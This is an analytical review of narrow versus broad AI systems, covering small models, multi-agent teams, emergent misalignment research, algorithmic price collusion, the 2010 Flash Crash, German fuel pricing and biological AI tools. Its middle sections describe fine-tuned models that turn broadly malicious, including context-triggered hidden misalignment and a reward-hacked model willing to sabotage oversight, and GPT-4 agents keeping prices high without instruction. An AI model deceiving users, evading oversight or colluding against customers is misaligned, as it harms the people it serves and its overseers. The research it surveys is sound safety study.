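A broad model may outperform a specialised one and still be more than a job needs. In *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI*, Belcak and colleagues (2025) point out that developers usually send all of an agent's requests to one large general model, though many are fairly simple, such as asking for a piece of text in a fixed format. They want small models to do most of this work, and outline a method for converting existing agents. The survey *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025) also recommends small models as the default, with large ones kept for the hardest cases, including complicated reasoning, very long documents and judgements that affect safety.

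A small language model can still be broad, because it can attempt most of the tasks a large one can. It becomes specialised when developers train it for a particular job or give it only one kind of request.

Testing large and small models on single requests can make them look more alike than they are. Suppose an agent must make 30 requests in a row, and one mistake ruins the task. A large model that is right 99.5% of the time would finish 86% of the tasks (0.995³⁰), while a small one that is right 98.5% of the time would finish 64%. If software could recognise each mistake and repeat the request once, and second attempts failed independently of first ones, the small model would finish more than 99% of the tasks. Small models are therefore much better suited to work that a program can check, such as filling in a form, than to work where nobody notices a mistake until the end.

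Price matters here because a small model can be retried more times for the same money. A benchmark that reports only accuracy would rank the large model first in both cases, even if the small one could complete the checkable task for a tenth of the price.

Average scores also don't show where the mistakes fall. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes systems that answer one question correctly and then give a confident wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. It cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that seemed similar. Suppose two systems each process 950 of 1,000 documents correctly. If one fails only on handwritten documents, staff can process those themselves, but if nobody can predict which 50 the other will get wrong, staff have to check all 1,000. A narrow system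 may have an advantage because its developers can often say more exactly what it is for, though they still have to find out how it behaves near the limits of that use.

Firms also consider things that benchmarks don't measure. A bank might prefer a weaker model that runs on its own computers and keeps customers' records private. Another firm might choose a general model that is slightly worse at every task to avoid dealing with twelve suppliers instead of one. Test scores are therefore a poor predictor of which systems firms will use most.

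### One agent against a team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran one of the most careful tests of whether agents should work together. They took nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and tried each as a single agent and in four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without checking them.
- In a centralised team, an orchestrator assigns the work and reviews the results.
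- Decentralised agents discuss the problem with one another until they agree.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator and also lets the agents talk to each other directly.

Every arrangement had the same instructions, tools and total budget for reasoning. There were 260 combinations across six benchmarks, with one model missing from the last two because it was no longer available. The changes below are relative to the single agent, so an 81% rise in financial analysis means the success rate went from 34.9% to 63.1%.

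| Task | Success of one agent | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +81% (centralised) | +57% |
| Research on the web | 31.8% | +9% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% (decentralised) | −11% |
| Tasks on a command line | 34.4% | +2% (independent) | −19% (centralised) |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% (hybrid) | −15% (independent) |
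| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −39% (hybrid) | −70% (independent) |

Across all the benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse on average, but some did far better and others far worse. The agents' logs show the reasons for these extremes. In financial analysis, one agent could study news and regulation, another company filings and a third the effects on operations, before the orchestrator combined their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent making a stone wall looked up the recipe, placed the stone and crafted the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, a second check supplies that everyone could already see, and a third do the only necessary work.

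Kim and colleagues rated the complexity of the two benchmarks at 0.41 and 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1. The important difference was that the financial questions divided into parts that agents could work on at the same time, whereas each move in Minecraft depended on the one before. This supports Ngo's argument about tasks that do not divide neatly and Shah's view that everything depends on how many tasks do. It also means Tomašev and colleagues chose a favourable example when they illustrated a patchwork AGI with four agents writing a financial report.

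Teams also helped less when the single agent was already good. Kim and colleagues found that adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent succeeded more than about 45% of the time. This pattern held in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark in software and command-line work, though those tests used only 20 tasks each. Office work was an exception, where decentralised teams improved on a single agent's 62.9%. The pattern is partly arithmetic, because an agent that succeeds 35% of the time could nearly triple its score, while one at 63% cannot even double it. As models improve, single agents should become the better choice on any fixed task. Developers will then attempt harder tasks, where a single agent may again fall below the threshold, so the finding does not imply that teams will disappear.

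Coordination also takes effort. Centralised teams took 27.7 turns on average where a single agent took 7.2, and achieved about a third as many successes per token, the unit of text that models process and companies charge for. The study's figures for error amplification, 17-fold for independent teams and about fourfold for centralised ones, estimate the extra computing work that failures between agents caused. Teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent, so the 17-fold figure greatly overstates how much a user would notice.

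The best team size depends on the model. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, did best with seven agents, while decentralised teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro peaked with fewer. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) puts the most efficient team for building web applications at about eight agents, because each agent then used the fewest tokens. But tokens per agent are a poor measure of efficiency. Eight agents that use 50,000 tokens each cost twice as much as one that uses 200,000, and a customer would also care whether they built a better application.

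The agents in Kim and colleagues' teams were all general language models. The researchers tried 13 teams that mixed stronger and weaker models or models from different companies. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored on average 12.6 percentage points below teams made entirely of the strong model, while mixed decentralised teams gained about 2 points. None of the agents had been trained for one particular job, which the researchers leave to future work. That would be the closest test of the worlds described by Drexler and by Tomašev and colleagues, because coordination could be worthwhile even where these teams lost if each specialist did its own part much better than any general model.

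## Experiments: safety failures in single models and in groups

Kim and colleagues measured how often agents finished their tasks, but a system that finishes its tasks can still be unsafe. Other researchers have looked for harmful behaviour, both in single models and in groups. The work on single models is directly relevant to Drexler's later view that developers can make narrow services by adapting a broad model.

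### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Developers often adapt a model by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on examples of the work they want it to do. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, a broad OpenAI model, on 6,000 programming requests. In each example, the assistant replied with code containing a security flaw that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. It praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and expressed a wish to take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment.

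*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the two controls in the original study. In one, the assistant answered the same requests with secure code. In the other, it wrote the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate reason, such as teaching a class. Neither control made the model broadly misaligned on the original tests, so neither programming practice nor insecure code alone caused the misalignment. The most likely cause is training on examples in which an assistant quietly harms the person it is supposed to help.

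The study's best-known figure, that the model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, is probably too high. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that this figure comes from eight questions the study's researchers picked because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions fixed in advance, the rate was 6%.

Other kinds of bad training data can have the same effect as insecure code. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. Every set made the model broadly misaligned, while matching sets of good advice did not. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice, which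 a developer checking the data would be more likely to miss, caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice.

Wang and colleagues also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by giving it higher scores for bad answers, without showing it any examples. It still became misaligned in several subjects. A score carries very little information, so the broader misbehaviour probably came from something the model had already learned.

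### Two explanations

Wang and colleagues think the broader misbehaviour came from characters the model had learned to imitate. A model trained on much of the web can imitate many kinds of people, including villains. When developers then train it on bad advice, one easy way for training to make that advice more likely is to strengthen a character who would give it, which also makes the character's other behaviour more likely. Drexler raised a similar worry in 2023 about a model that plays a power-seeking machine.

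To test the idea, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into components that people can try to interpret. One of the 2.1 million components responded most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" component in the original GPT-4o made the model give misaligned answers, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced misalignment. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the component and saw the behaviour change. The misaligned reasoning models also sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy" or a similar character.

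The other explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the good behaviour that developers trained into the model. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models that started out better aligned lost more alignment, with a correlation of −0.60. But a model with a high score can fall further, and they acknowledge that the pattern may reflect sensitivity to fine-tuning in general. Wang and colleagues also repeated their fine-tuning on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, so the loss of safety training can't be the whole explanation.

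Either way, the result depends on what was in the model before fine-tuning. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment spreads unevenly across questions. They used a model's internal activity before the narrow fine-tuning to partly predict which questions it would answer badly afterward.

### How often it happens

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and on 12 models that anyone can download, which range from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They asked each model to complete 240 sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", and had another model score the completions. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would end the friendship when it had been fine-tuned on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun when it had been fine-tuned on insecure code.

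GPT-4o became misaligned again. Of the 12 downloadable models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B did so in both training runs, and three more did so in one run. All the models with a consistent effect had at least about 200 billion parameters, and the correlation between effect size and model size across the whole sample was 0.67. That correlation depends on a few very large models, but *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also found that alignment fell in all four of the large models it covers. These results count against Thorstad's expectation that training errors would become less serious as systems learn from a wider range of situations. Here, narrow training tended to cause more misalignment in the larger models, which generally know more.

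Schreiber and Goldstein are optimistic that misalignment can be prevented, because the models usually learned the narrow skill first. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93% of the insecure-coding skill after eight of 40 training steps, before any misalignment appeared. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped training before the model became misaligned and kept at least 90% of the skill. However, Schreiber and Goldstein counted a model as safe if its score did not differ significantly from that of a matching model trained on secure code, a test that can miss small differences. Stopping early failed for the 12 models that learned to give reckless medical advice. All of them became misaligned, and none could have been stopped before that with 90% of the skill. Comparing them with the coding models is slightly unfair, since many of the test sentences are about safety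 and harm, the subjects on which the medical models had learned to be reckless.

Mixing in ordinary data also seems to help. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), half of the training examples were ordinary conversation, and only one of six small fine-tuned models showed significant misalignment, in 18% of its answers. But Dubiński and colleagues found that such mixtures can hide misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and harmless conversation. Even when 90% of the examples were insecure code, the model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. When they told it to format its answers as a computer program, the rate rose to 25%, and it was still 22% when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

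In another of their experiments, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model answered the ordinary questions normally but sometimes gave misaligned answers when the subject was related to fish. When a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, nearly 9% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none for a user who was bored on a road trip.

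The same method revealed misalignment in one of the original controls that had seemed free of it. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on insecure code meant for teaching gave misaligned answers 7% of the time when the question came with a similar note about preparing a class. GPT-4o did so only 0.3% of the time.

Training on good examples afterwards works much better. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, and reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1% with 120 examples of secure code. Dubiński and colleagues used 10,000 helpful conversations and still found a rate of 0.4% when they asked for the programming format. That rate is small, but a service with a million users might still produce misaligned answers quite often.

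### Why a narrow service can have broad faults

Suppose a chain of garages fine-tunes a broad model on old advice from its mechanics, much of it wrong. The company tests the model on brakes and oil changes and corrects the mistakes it finds. It has no reason to test the model on money, medicine or politics, but customers might ask about them. A program built from scratch for car repairs could also give bad advice about brakes, but it could not recommend robbing a bank. Although the company sells only car advice, the fine-tuned model's faults can extend to any subject the base model covers.

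The company can reduce the danger by blocking questions about other subjects, though the filter has to work on every request. It could also test the model on a wide range of tasks after fine-tuning, which costs more than testing it only on the task it was made for.

Real training data is rarely as bad as the data in these experiments. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text written by people, they found broad misalignment only if the model had become slightly incoherent or had already been slightly misaligned. A model they rewarded for cheating on real programming tasks became more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight, but not malicious in general. The garage company is therefore unlikely to get a generally malicious model and should worry more about one that has learned to conceal bad work. Nearly all of these tests score what a model writes in reply to a question,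 and an agent that writes something alarming may not act on it.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) reports the founding experiment on pricing by groups of AI systems. Simple programs competed in a simulated market, each setting one firm's price to earn as much as possible. The programs could not send messages, and the researchers did not instruct them to cooperate or give them information about how the market worked.

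The programs used Q-learning, a method of trial and error. Each could choose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices of the previous round. Two firms with 15 prices each can produce 225 situations, so a program kept a table of 225 × 15 = 3,375 numbers. Each number, Q(s, a), estimated the long-run profit from charging price a in situation s. After every round the program corrected one number:

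new Q(s, a) = (1 − α) × old Q(s, a) + α × [π + δ × the highest Q in the next situation]

Here π is the profit just earned, α sets how fast the program learns, and δ sets how much weight future profit gets. The programs first chose prices at random, then relied more and more on the table.

Calvano and colleagues measured the result with the fraction Δ = (π̄ − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π̄ is the average profit, πᴺ the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ the profit if a monopolist set both prices. Δ is 0 under full competition and 1 under full monopoly. They ran 1,000 sessions for each setting, and the average Δ was between 70% and 90%. In their main experiment, Δ was 85% with two firms, 64% with three and 56% with four.

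High prices might only mean that the programs had learned badly. To rule this out, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other cut its own price in the next round, and both then returned to the old level, usually within five to seven rounds. For example, if both had been charging 1.78 for a product that cost 1 to make, the other program cut its price to about 1.54. In more than 95% of cases, the program that cut first made less profit than if it had kept its price unchanged. The petrol stations in the earlier example faced the same threat of retaliation.

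Two controls support this explanation. In one, the programs had no memory, so they could not punish a rival for an earlier price cut. In the other, they maximized only immediate profit, so the prospect of later punishment could not affect their pricing. Profits stayed close to the competitive level in both.

The obvious weakness is that the programs learned slowly, needing about 850,000 rounds to settle with typical settings. A shop that changed its prices once a day would need more than 2,300 years, and one that changed them every minute would need about 19 months. Prices began to rise much earlier, but few firms would pay for such a long period of experiments with real customers.

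### The same market with language models

Language models remove most of this obstacle because they arrive already trained. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two copies of GPT-4 run competing firms in almost the same simulated market. Each copy saw up to 100 rounds of past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for itself. The researchers instructed each copy to maximise long-run profit and did not tell it that its rival was a machine.

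The researchers ran 21 sessions of 300 rounds with each of two sets of instructions, and prices ended up above the competitive level with both. In one set, they repeatedly told the agent not to do anything that undermines profitability. In the other, they noted that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. The first set led to substantially higher prices than the second, with profits close to those of a monopoly. A lawyer checking either set for signs of price fixing would probably find none.

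GPT-4 wrote down its plans, so Fish and colleagues could search them for the reasons behind its prices. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. The researchers then restarted each session from an early point, replacing the agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and the agents set higher prices than before. The notes therefore had some influence on the prices, but fewer than 0.3% of all their sentences mentioned price wars, so avoiding them was hardly the only reason.

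Fish and colleagues report in a later version of the paper that the result also holds for GPT-5.2, a much more capable model, and for rivals that use different pricing programs. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) describes a related form of collusion, in which agents that could supply several products divided the market between them.

Calvano and colleagues' pricing system was a table of 3,375 numbers, about as narrow as an AI system can be. GPT-4 is broad, yet both kept prices high. Breadth made this quicker and cheaper to achieve, and it made the strategy harder to inspect, because researchers can look up what a table will do in every situation, while a language model's written plans are only a partial guide to its behaviour.

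In these very simple markets, customers follow a fixed formula and no manager overrules a price. When Calvano and colleagues added some complications, collusion weakened but did not disappear. The profit measure fell from 85% to between 70% and 80% when demand varied randomly, and to 76% when one firm's costs were half the other's. These checks make the result more credible as a warning, but they cannot show how much real customers are overpaying.

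### Shared resources and errors

Agents can also ruin something they all depend on. Suppose five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and the stock left after each month's catch doubles, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tonnes, 50 remain and the stock returns to 100, so they can fish indefinitely. If each tries to take 12 tonnes, the stock drops to 80 tonnes after one month and 40 after two, and in the third month they empty the lake. An agent fishing alone could take 12 tonnes every month without depleting the stock.

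*Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) examines language-model agents that share an energy supply, and cites an earlier study in which most groups of agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. It adds a calculation of whether a single planner could have sustained the supply. Without this baseline, an inadequate supply could be mistaken for a failure by the group.

A company that replaces its agents with ones that reason better should not assume that they will cooperate better. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to pay into a common fund, which the experimenter increases and divides equally. For example, if four players have $10 each and the experimenter doubles the fund, everyone ends with $20 if they all pay in everything. But a player gets back only 50 cents of each dollar they pay in, so keeping the money is always better for the individual. *Corrupted by Reasoning*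 (2025) reports that reasoning models become free-riders in such games. People also tend to contribute less as the rounds go on, so free-riding is not unique to machines.

Errors spread between agents even when all the agents have the same goal. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tries to predict when the last agent in a group will be wrong. It scores each method by the chance that the method assigns a higher risk to a wrong answer than to a right one, so guessing would score 0.5. A method that accounts for how each agent responded to earlier agents scored about 0.05 higher on average than an established method. The gain is modest, but the interaction between agents does contain information that examining only the final agent would miss.

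### What tests of one model would catch

Fish and colleagues tested several models in a market without rivals before testing GPT-4 in competition. They chose GPT-4 because it was the best at finding the most profitable price. This was a sensible test of competence, and a company buying a pricing agent would probably run something similar. But passing it shows only that an agent can find the monopoly price when it has no competitors.

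A better test would give one agent an invented history of a rival's prices and see whether it undercuts them. This could reveal a reluctance to compete, but whether that does any harm depends on the rival. Even a reluctant agent might have to lower its price against a program that always undercuts it. Testing Q-learning programs before use would reveal nothing, because they learn to punish price cuts only by dealing with each other. Calvano and colleagues found that the strategies differed from one session to the next, so a result for one pair is weak evidence about another.

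| Failure | Would testing one model catch it? | What the test needs |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment after narrow fine-tuning | Usually | Questions far outside the model's task |
| Misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Only if testers guess the context | Prompts that resemble the training data |
| High prices without communication | Mostly not | Rivals, repeated rounds and a competitive price for comparison |
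| Overuse of a shared resource | Mostly not | Several agents and a limited supply |
| Errors that spread | Partly | Faulty messages from other agents |

Laboratory conditions probably make the first two kinds of failure look easier to catch than they are. The researchers put the bad examples into the training data themselves, so they knew to try a fishing trip or a request for computer code. A company that buys a fine-tuned model may not know what the model was trained on. The group experiments are biased in a different way, because the researchers built markets and shared supplies in which self-interest harms the group. Nobody can infer from these experiments how common such arrangements are outside the laboratory.

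Testing groups directly would take many experiments. Ten models can form 55 pairs and 715 groups of four if a group can include copies of the same model, before anyone varies the instructions. For errors, *From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs less testing. The researchers measured how individual agents respond to different kinds of mistake in their inputs, then combined the measurements to predict how far errors would spread through the group. Across six ways of organising the agents, the predicted and actual rankings of the test conditions had a correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a simpler statistical method. All the agents ran on Qwen models and worked on questions of knowledge and reasoning. An equivalent method for prices would be harder to build, because a pricing agent's response to its rival can change as the two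 learn from each other.

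## Observation: narrow systems in markets and biology

Laboratory experiments don't show how much harm real systems do. Narrow programs have traded shares and set prices for long enough to provide part of the answer. In biology, narrow models have so far brought large benefits, and the worry is that someone might misuse them later.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010 the main American share indexes, already down more than 4% since the previous day, fell another 5 to 6% within minutes and then recovered almost as quickly. *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) is the official account, written by the staffs of the CFTC and SEC, which regulate American futures and securities markets. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited version of its summary.

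The trouble began in the E-Mini, a futures contract that investors use to bet on the S&P 500 index of large American companies or to insure against a fall in it. Investors were nervous about Greek debt that day, and by 2:30 p.m. offers to buy E-Minis had shrunk from nearly $6 billion to $2.65 billion. At 2:32 a large mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as insurance for shares it owned. The program was set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, and it finished in 20 minutes. The same company had once needed more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using a mixture of human traders and programs that took price and time into account.

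Volume was a poor guide to how much investors wanted to buy. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very quickly and avoid holding much for long, bought many of the first contracts. Once these firms had built up about 3,300 contracts, they began selling too, and soon they were trading largely with one another. Suppose 10,000 contracts trade in one minute and the selling program therefore offers 900 in the next. If the high-frequency traders then trade an extra 10,000 among themselves, the program doubles its rate to 1,800, although no new buyer has arrived.

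Something like this happened at 2:45, when high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts in about 15 seconds but added only about 200 to their holdings. The E-Mini, which had already fallen by roughly 3% in four minutes, fell by another 1.7% in those 15 seconds. Offers to buy were down to about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange halted trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. During such a halt traders can still place and cancel orders, but the exchange executes none of them (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, *The Flash Crash*). Selling eased, more buyers appeared, and the price began to climb soon after trading resumed.

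Shares in some individual companies fell much further. Many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell shares had built automatic pauses into their trading programs, and the fall in the E-Mini triggered them. Staff then had to work out whether the prices were real, and a significant number of firms withdrew from the market completely. For an order to sell at the best available price, there might then be only a placeholder bid of one cent, which firms posted because the rules required them always to quote a price. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from about $40 to one cent in three minutes and were back at $39.51 a minute later, according to a passage quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016).

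The exchanges and the industry's regulator later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made between 2:40 and 3:00 at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. But over 98% of the shares traded in those 20 minutes sold within 10% of their 2:40 price, and the main indexes closed about 3% down.

When the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini, everyone stopped at once and buyers had time to return, but when firms paused separately, buyers disappeared while sell orders kept coming in. Each firm's pause was a sensible precaution, and an inspector who tested that firm's program alone would probably have approved it. Regulators and exchanges afterwards tried out a common rule that stopped trading in a share on every American market for five minutes if its price had moved by 10% in the previous five.

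### Why experts still disagree about the cause

The regulators' staff did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) notes that press reports widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, a fund manager in Kansas. The company denied doing any damage. In a statement quoted in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, it said that the market normally absorbs trades of that size easily and that the E-Mini had risen during its sale.

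The program had sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, or roughly 2,700 a minute. It sold the other 40,000 in about six minutes, more than twice as fast, while prices were rising rapidly, so the order cannot have been enough to cause a crash by itself. It did its damage while buyers were scarce, and the regulators' staff likewise blamed the order together with the state of the market.

Kirilenko and colleagues had records of every E-Mini trade on 6 May and the three days before, from more than 15,000 accounts. They classed 16 of these accounts as high-frequency traders. Together, these traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, so they could not have taken on anything like 75,000. The relation between their holdings and the price also stayed much the same while the price fell. In a 2014 version of the paper, Kirilenko and colleagues wrote that these firms did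 not cause the crash but contributed to it, because they insisted on trading immediately, ahead of others. So the programs seem to have behaved on 6 May much as they did on an ordinary day.

In April 2015 the American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, a day trader in London, of contributing to the crash by "spoofing", according to the futures industry's trade association (FIA, 2015). A spoofer places large orders that he intends to cancel, to give a false impression of supply or demand. Aldrich and colleagues examined every order in the E-Mini, millisecond by millisecond, and thought it highly unlikely that Sarao had caused the crash. His orders were far from the current price, and the researchers found that such orders have almost no effect on later price movements.

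Two other explanations concern the links between markets. Menkveld and Yueshen, in another paper called *The Flash Crash*, suggest that traders who normally keep prices in line across markets stopped doing so, which left the large seller with only the buyers in one market. An INSEAD Knowledge article on this research adds that the shares whose prices first diverged between exchanges were also the first to crash. Aldrich and colleagues noticed that some trade reports arrived later and later as the crash began. Prices started to recover just after the delay reached 90 seconds, when the system began to label those reports as late. The researchers could not tell whether the delay had frightened buyers away or was only a by-product of heavy trading, and the regulators' staff did not think delays were the main cause.

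Several of these accounts could be true together, and nobody can rerun the day to test them. Aldrich and colleagues also point out that outsiders never saw the instructions inside the trading programs. This is a problem for proposals to control groups of AI systems through liability, because investigators had a time-stamped record of every order in the market where the crash began and were still arguing about who was responsible six years later.

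The selling program followed a very simple, fixed rule and learned nothing, so many people would hesitate to call it AI. A program with a slightly better rule, such as one that sold more slowly when the price fell, would have been safer and just as narrow.

### Petrol prices in Germany

German petrol stations are a slower case, and their pricing programs probably did learn. Machine-learning software that adjusts prices became widely available to the stations in 2017. The law already required them to report their prices, so Assad, Clark and colleagues could track how profit margins changed (*Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, 2024).

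Nobody had a list of the stations that used the software. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary also called *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, describe how the team inferred it from four features of each station's prices:

- how many times a day the price changed
- how fast it followed a rival's change
- how it responded to the price of crude oil
- how it responded to local weather

For each feature, the team found the week in which a station's behaviour changed most sharply. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of those weeks fell within four weeks of each other. About 20% of stations qualified, and most of the changes dated from the summer of 2017, when the suppliers began promoting their products. That timing makes the method more believable, though it must still have misclassified some stations.

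Comparing adopters with other stations could mislead, because something like a busy new road might lead a station both to install the software and to raise its prices. The team therefore used the share of a brand's stations that had adopted to predict whether any particular station would. A head office may help to pay for new technology across the brand, and that decision has little to do with conditions on one street. With this method, they estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%.

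Most importantly, stations with no local rival gained nothing measurable from the software, which the average conceals. If the software had simply been better at judging what drivers would pay, those stations should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only where every station had adopted the software, to almost 40% above those in markets where none had. An early draft of the study gave lower estimates, 9% for adopters facing competition and 28% where two rivals had both adopted, but showed the same pattern.

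Suppose a station makes 8 cents on each litre. A 40% increase in that margin adds 3.2 cents a litre, or €1.60 on a 50-litre tank. Few drivers would notice, but 1,000 stations that each sold 3 million litres a year would together collect an extra €96 million a year.

Where every station had adopted pricing software, a station became more likely to answer a rival's price cut with an immediate cut of its own, but its response to price rises did not change. The same threat of retaliation kept prices high in the simulated markets of Calvano and colleagues. The German study is the best evidence outside a laboratory that pricing programs can soften competition without being instructed to, but it is indirect. Clark and Ershov know of no direct evidence that any fuel brand or software supplier acted against competition, and nobody has established whether rival stations were using the same product.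 If they were, one supplier could be coordinating prices for all its customers, perhaps unintentionally, and an authority could deal with it by inspecting that supplier. If they were using different products, inspecting any one of them would probably show very little.

In most countries, a company that independently adopts pricing software breaks no competition law, because a violation requires communication between rivals. Clark and Ershov suggest that authorities could test pricing programs in simulated markets before companies use them, to find ones that punish price cuts. Such a test would miss programs like those of Calvano and colleagues, which learn to do this only by interacting with their rivals.

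Germany did restrict petrol pricing in 2026, but for a different reason. The blockade of the Strait of Hormuz had pushed up fuel prices, and since 1 April stations have been allowed to raise them only once a day, at noon (Mondaq, *Fuel Prices And Competition Law*). The president of the German competition authority said he had seen up to 50 price changes a day at a single station before the rule (Bundeskartellamt, 2026). By 11 May, 2,995 of 15,240 stations had apparently broken the rule at least once (Obremski, *Co piąta stacja benzynowa naruszyła przepisy. Niemcy nie dowierzają*). The operators blamed slow connections between tills, price signs and the reporting system.

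The noon rule makes prices easier for drivers to compare, but stations may still cut prices at any time, so rivals can still retaliate instantly. The rule could even discourage price cuts, because a station that starts a price war has to keep the lower price until the next day.

### AlphaFold

Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, one of the most successful narrow systems in science, only predicts the shapes of proteins. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does in the body. Working out a shape by experiment can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts it from the order of the molecules in the chain.

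Jumper and colleagues described the second version in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021). They had entered it in a 2020 competition to predict protein shapes that experimenters had found but not yet published. Its median score was about 92 out of 100, and the organisers considered a score of around 90 comparable to an experimental result. By the summer of 2022, DeepMind and its partners had published free predictions for more than 200 million proteins, while experimenters had worked out the shapes of fewer than 200,000. Two of the system's developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

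AlphaFold is a service in Drexler's sense, and the arguments about power-seeking do not apply to it. Anyone who thinks scientific progress justifies the dangers of broad systems has to explain why narrow systems like AlphaFold would not produce enough of that progress.

Narrow systems might not do as well on other medical problems, because protein folding suited machine learning unusually well. Experimenters had spent decades building a public archive of solved protein shapes, and a competition provided a clear score for predictions. Many problems in medicine have neither a comparable archive nor a clear score. Predicting a protein's shape is also only an early step towards a drug, which still has to pass years of trials.

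### Specialised models and chat models in biology

Narrowness is less reassuring when people intend harm. Biological design models are related to AlphaFold, but many work in the opposite direction, proposing new molecules or genetic sequences with properties a scientist specifies. Researchers use them to look for medicines and vaccines. The same ability could help someone make a disease more harmful, although a design on a computer is still far from a weapon.

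RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to measure this danger in their *Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools* (2025). They assessed 57 leading tools and placed 13 in the category of greatest concern. Eight of the 13 were fully open, so anyone could download them. The index rates potential rather than actual misuse, so it is more useful for deciding which tools to examine first than for estimating the chance of an attack.

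Epoch AI surveyed 375 biological models in 2025 and found that only 3% had any safeguards. That percentage overstates the gap, because some models, such as one for studying crop yields, may not need them. The lack of safeguards matters most for the few tools at the top of the index. Once such a tool is public, its developer cannot withdraw the copies, see who is using them or refuse a dangerous request.

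Chat models raise a different worry, that they might give an untrained person the knowledge and patient advice that only an expert could have offered before. Hong and colleagues tested this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026), a randomised trial with 153 novices. Some could use language models and the internet for a series of laboratory tasks, and the others had only the internet. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed the central series, against 6.6% in the internet-only group, a difference of about one person.

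The novices with language models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial rules out a very large effect from those models but is consistent with either a slight hindrance or more than double the success rate. The models date from mid-2025, and current ones may do better.

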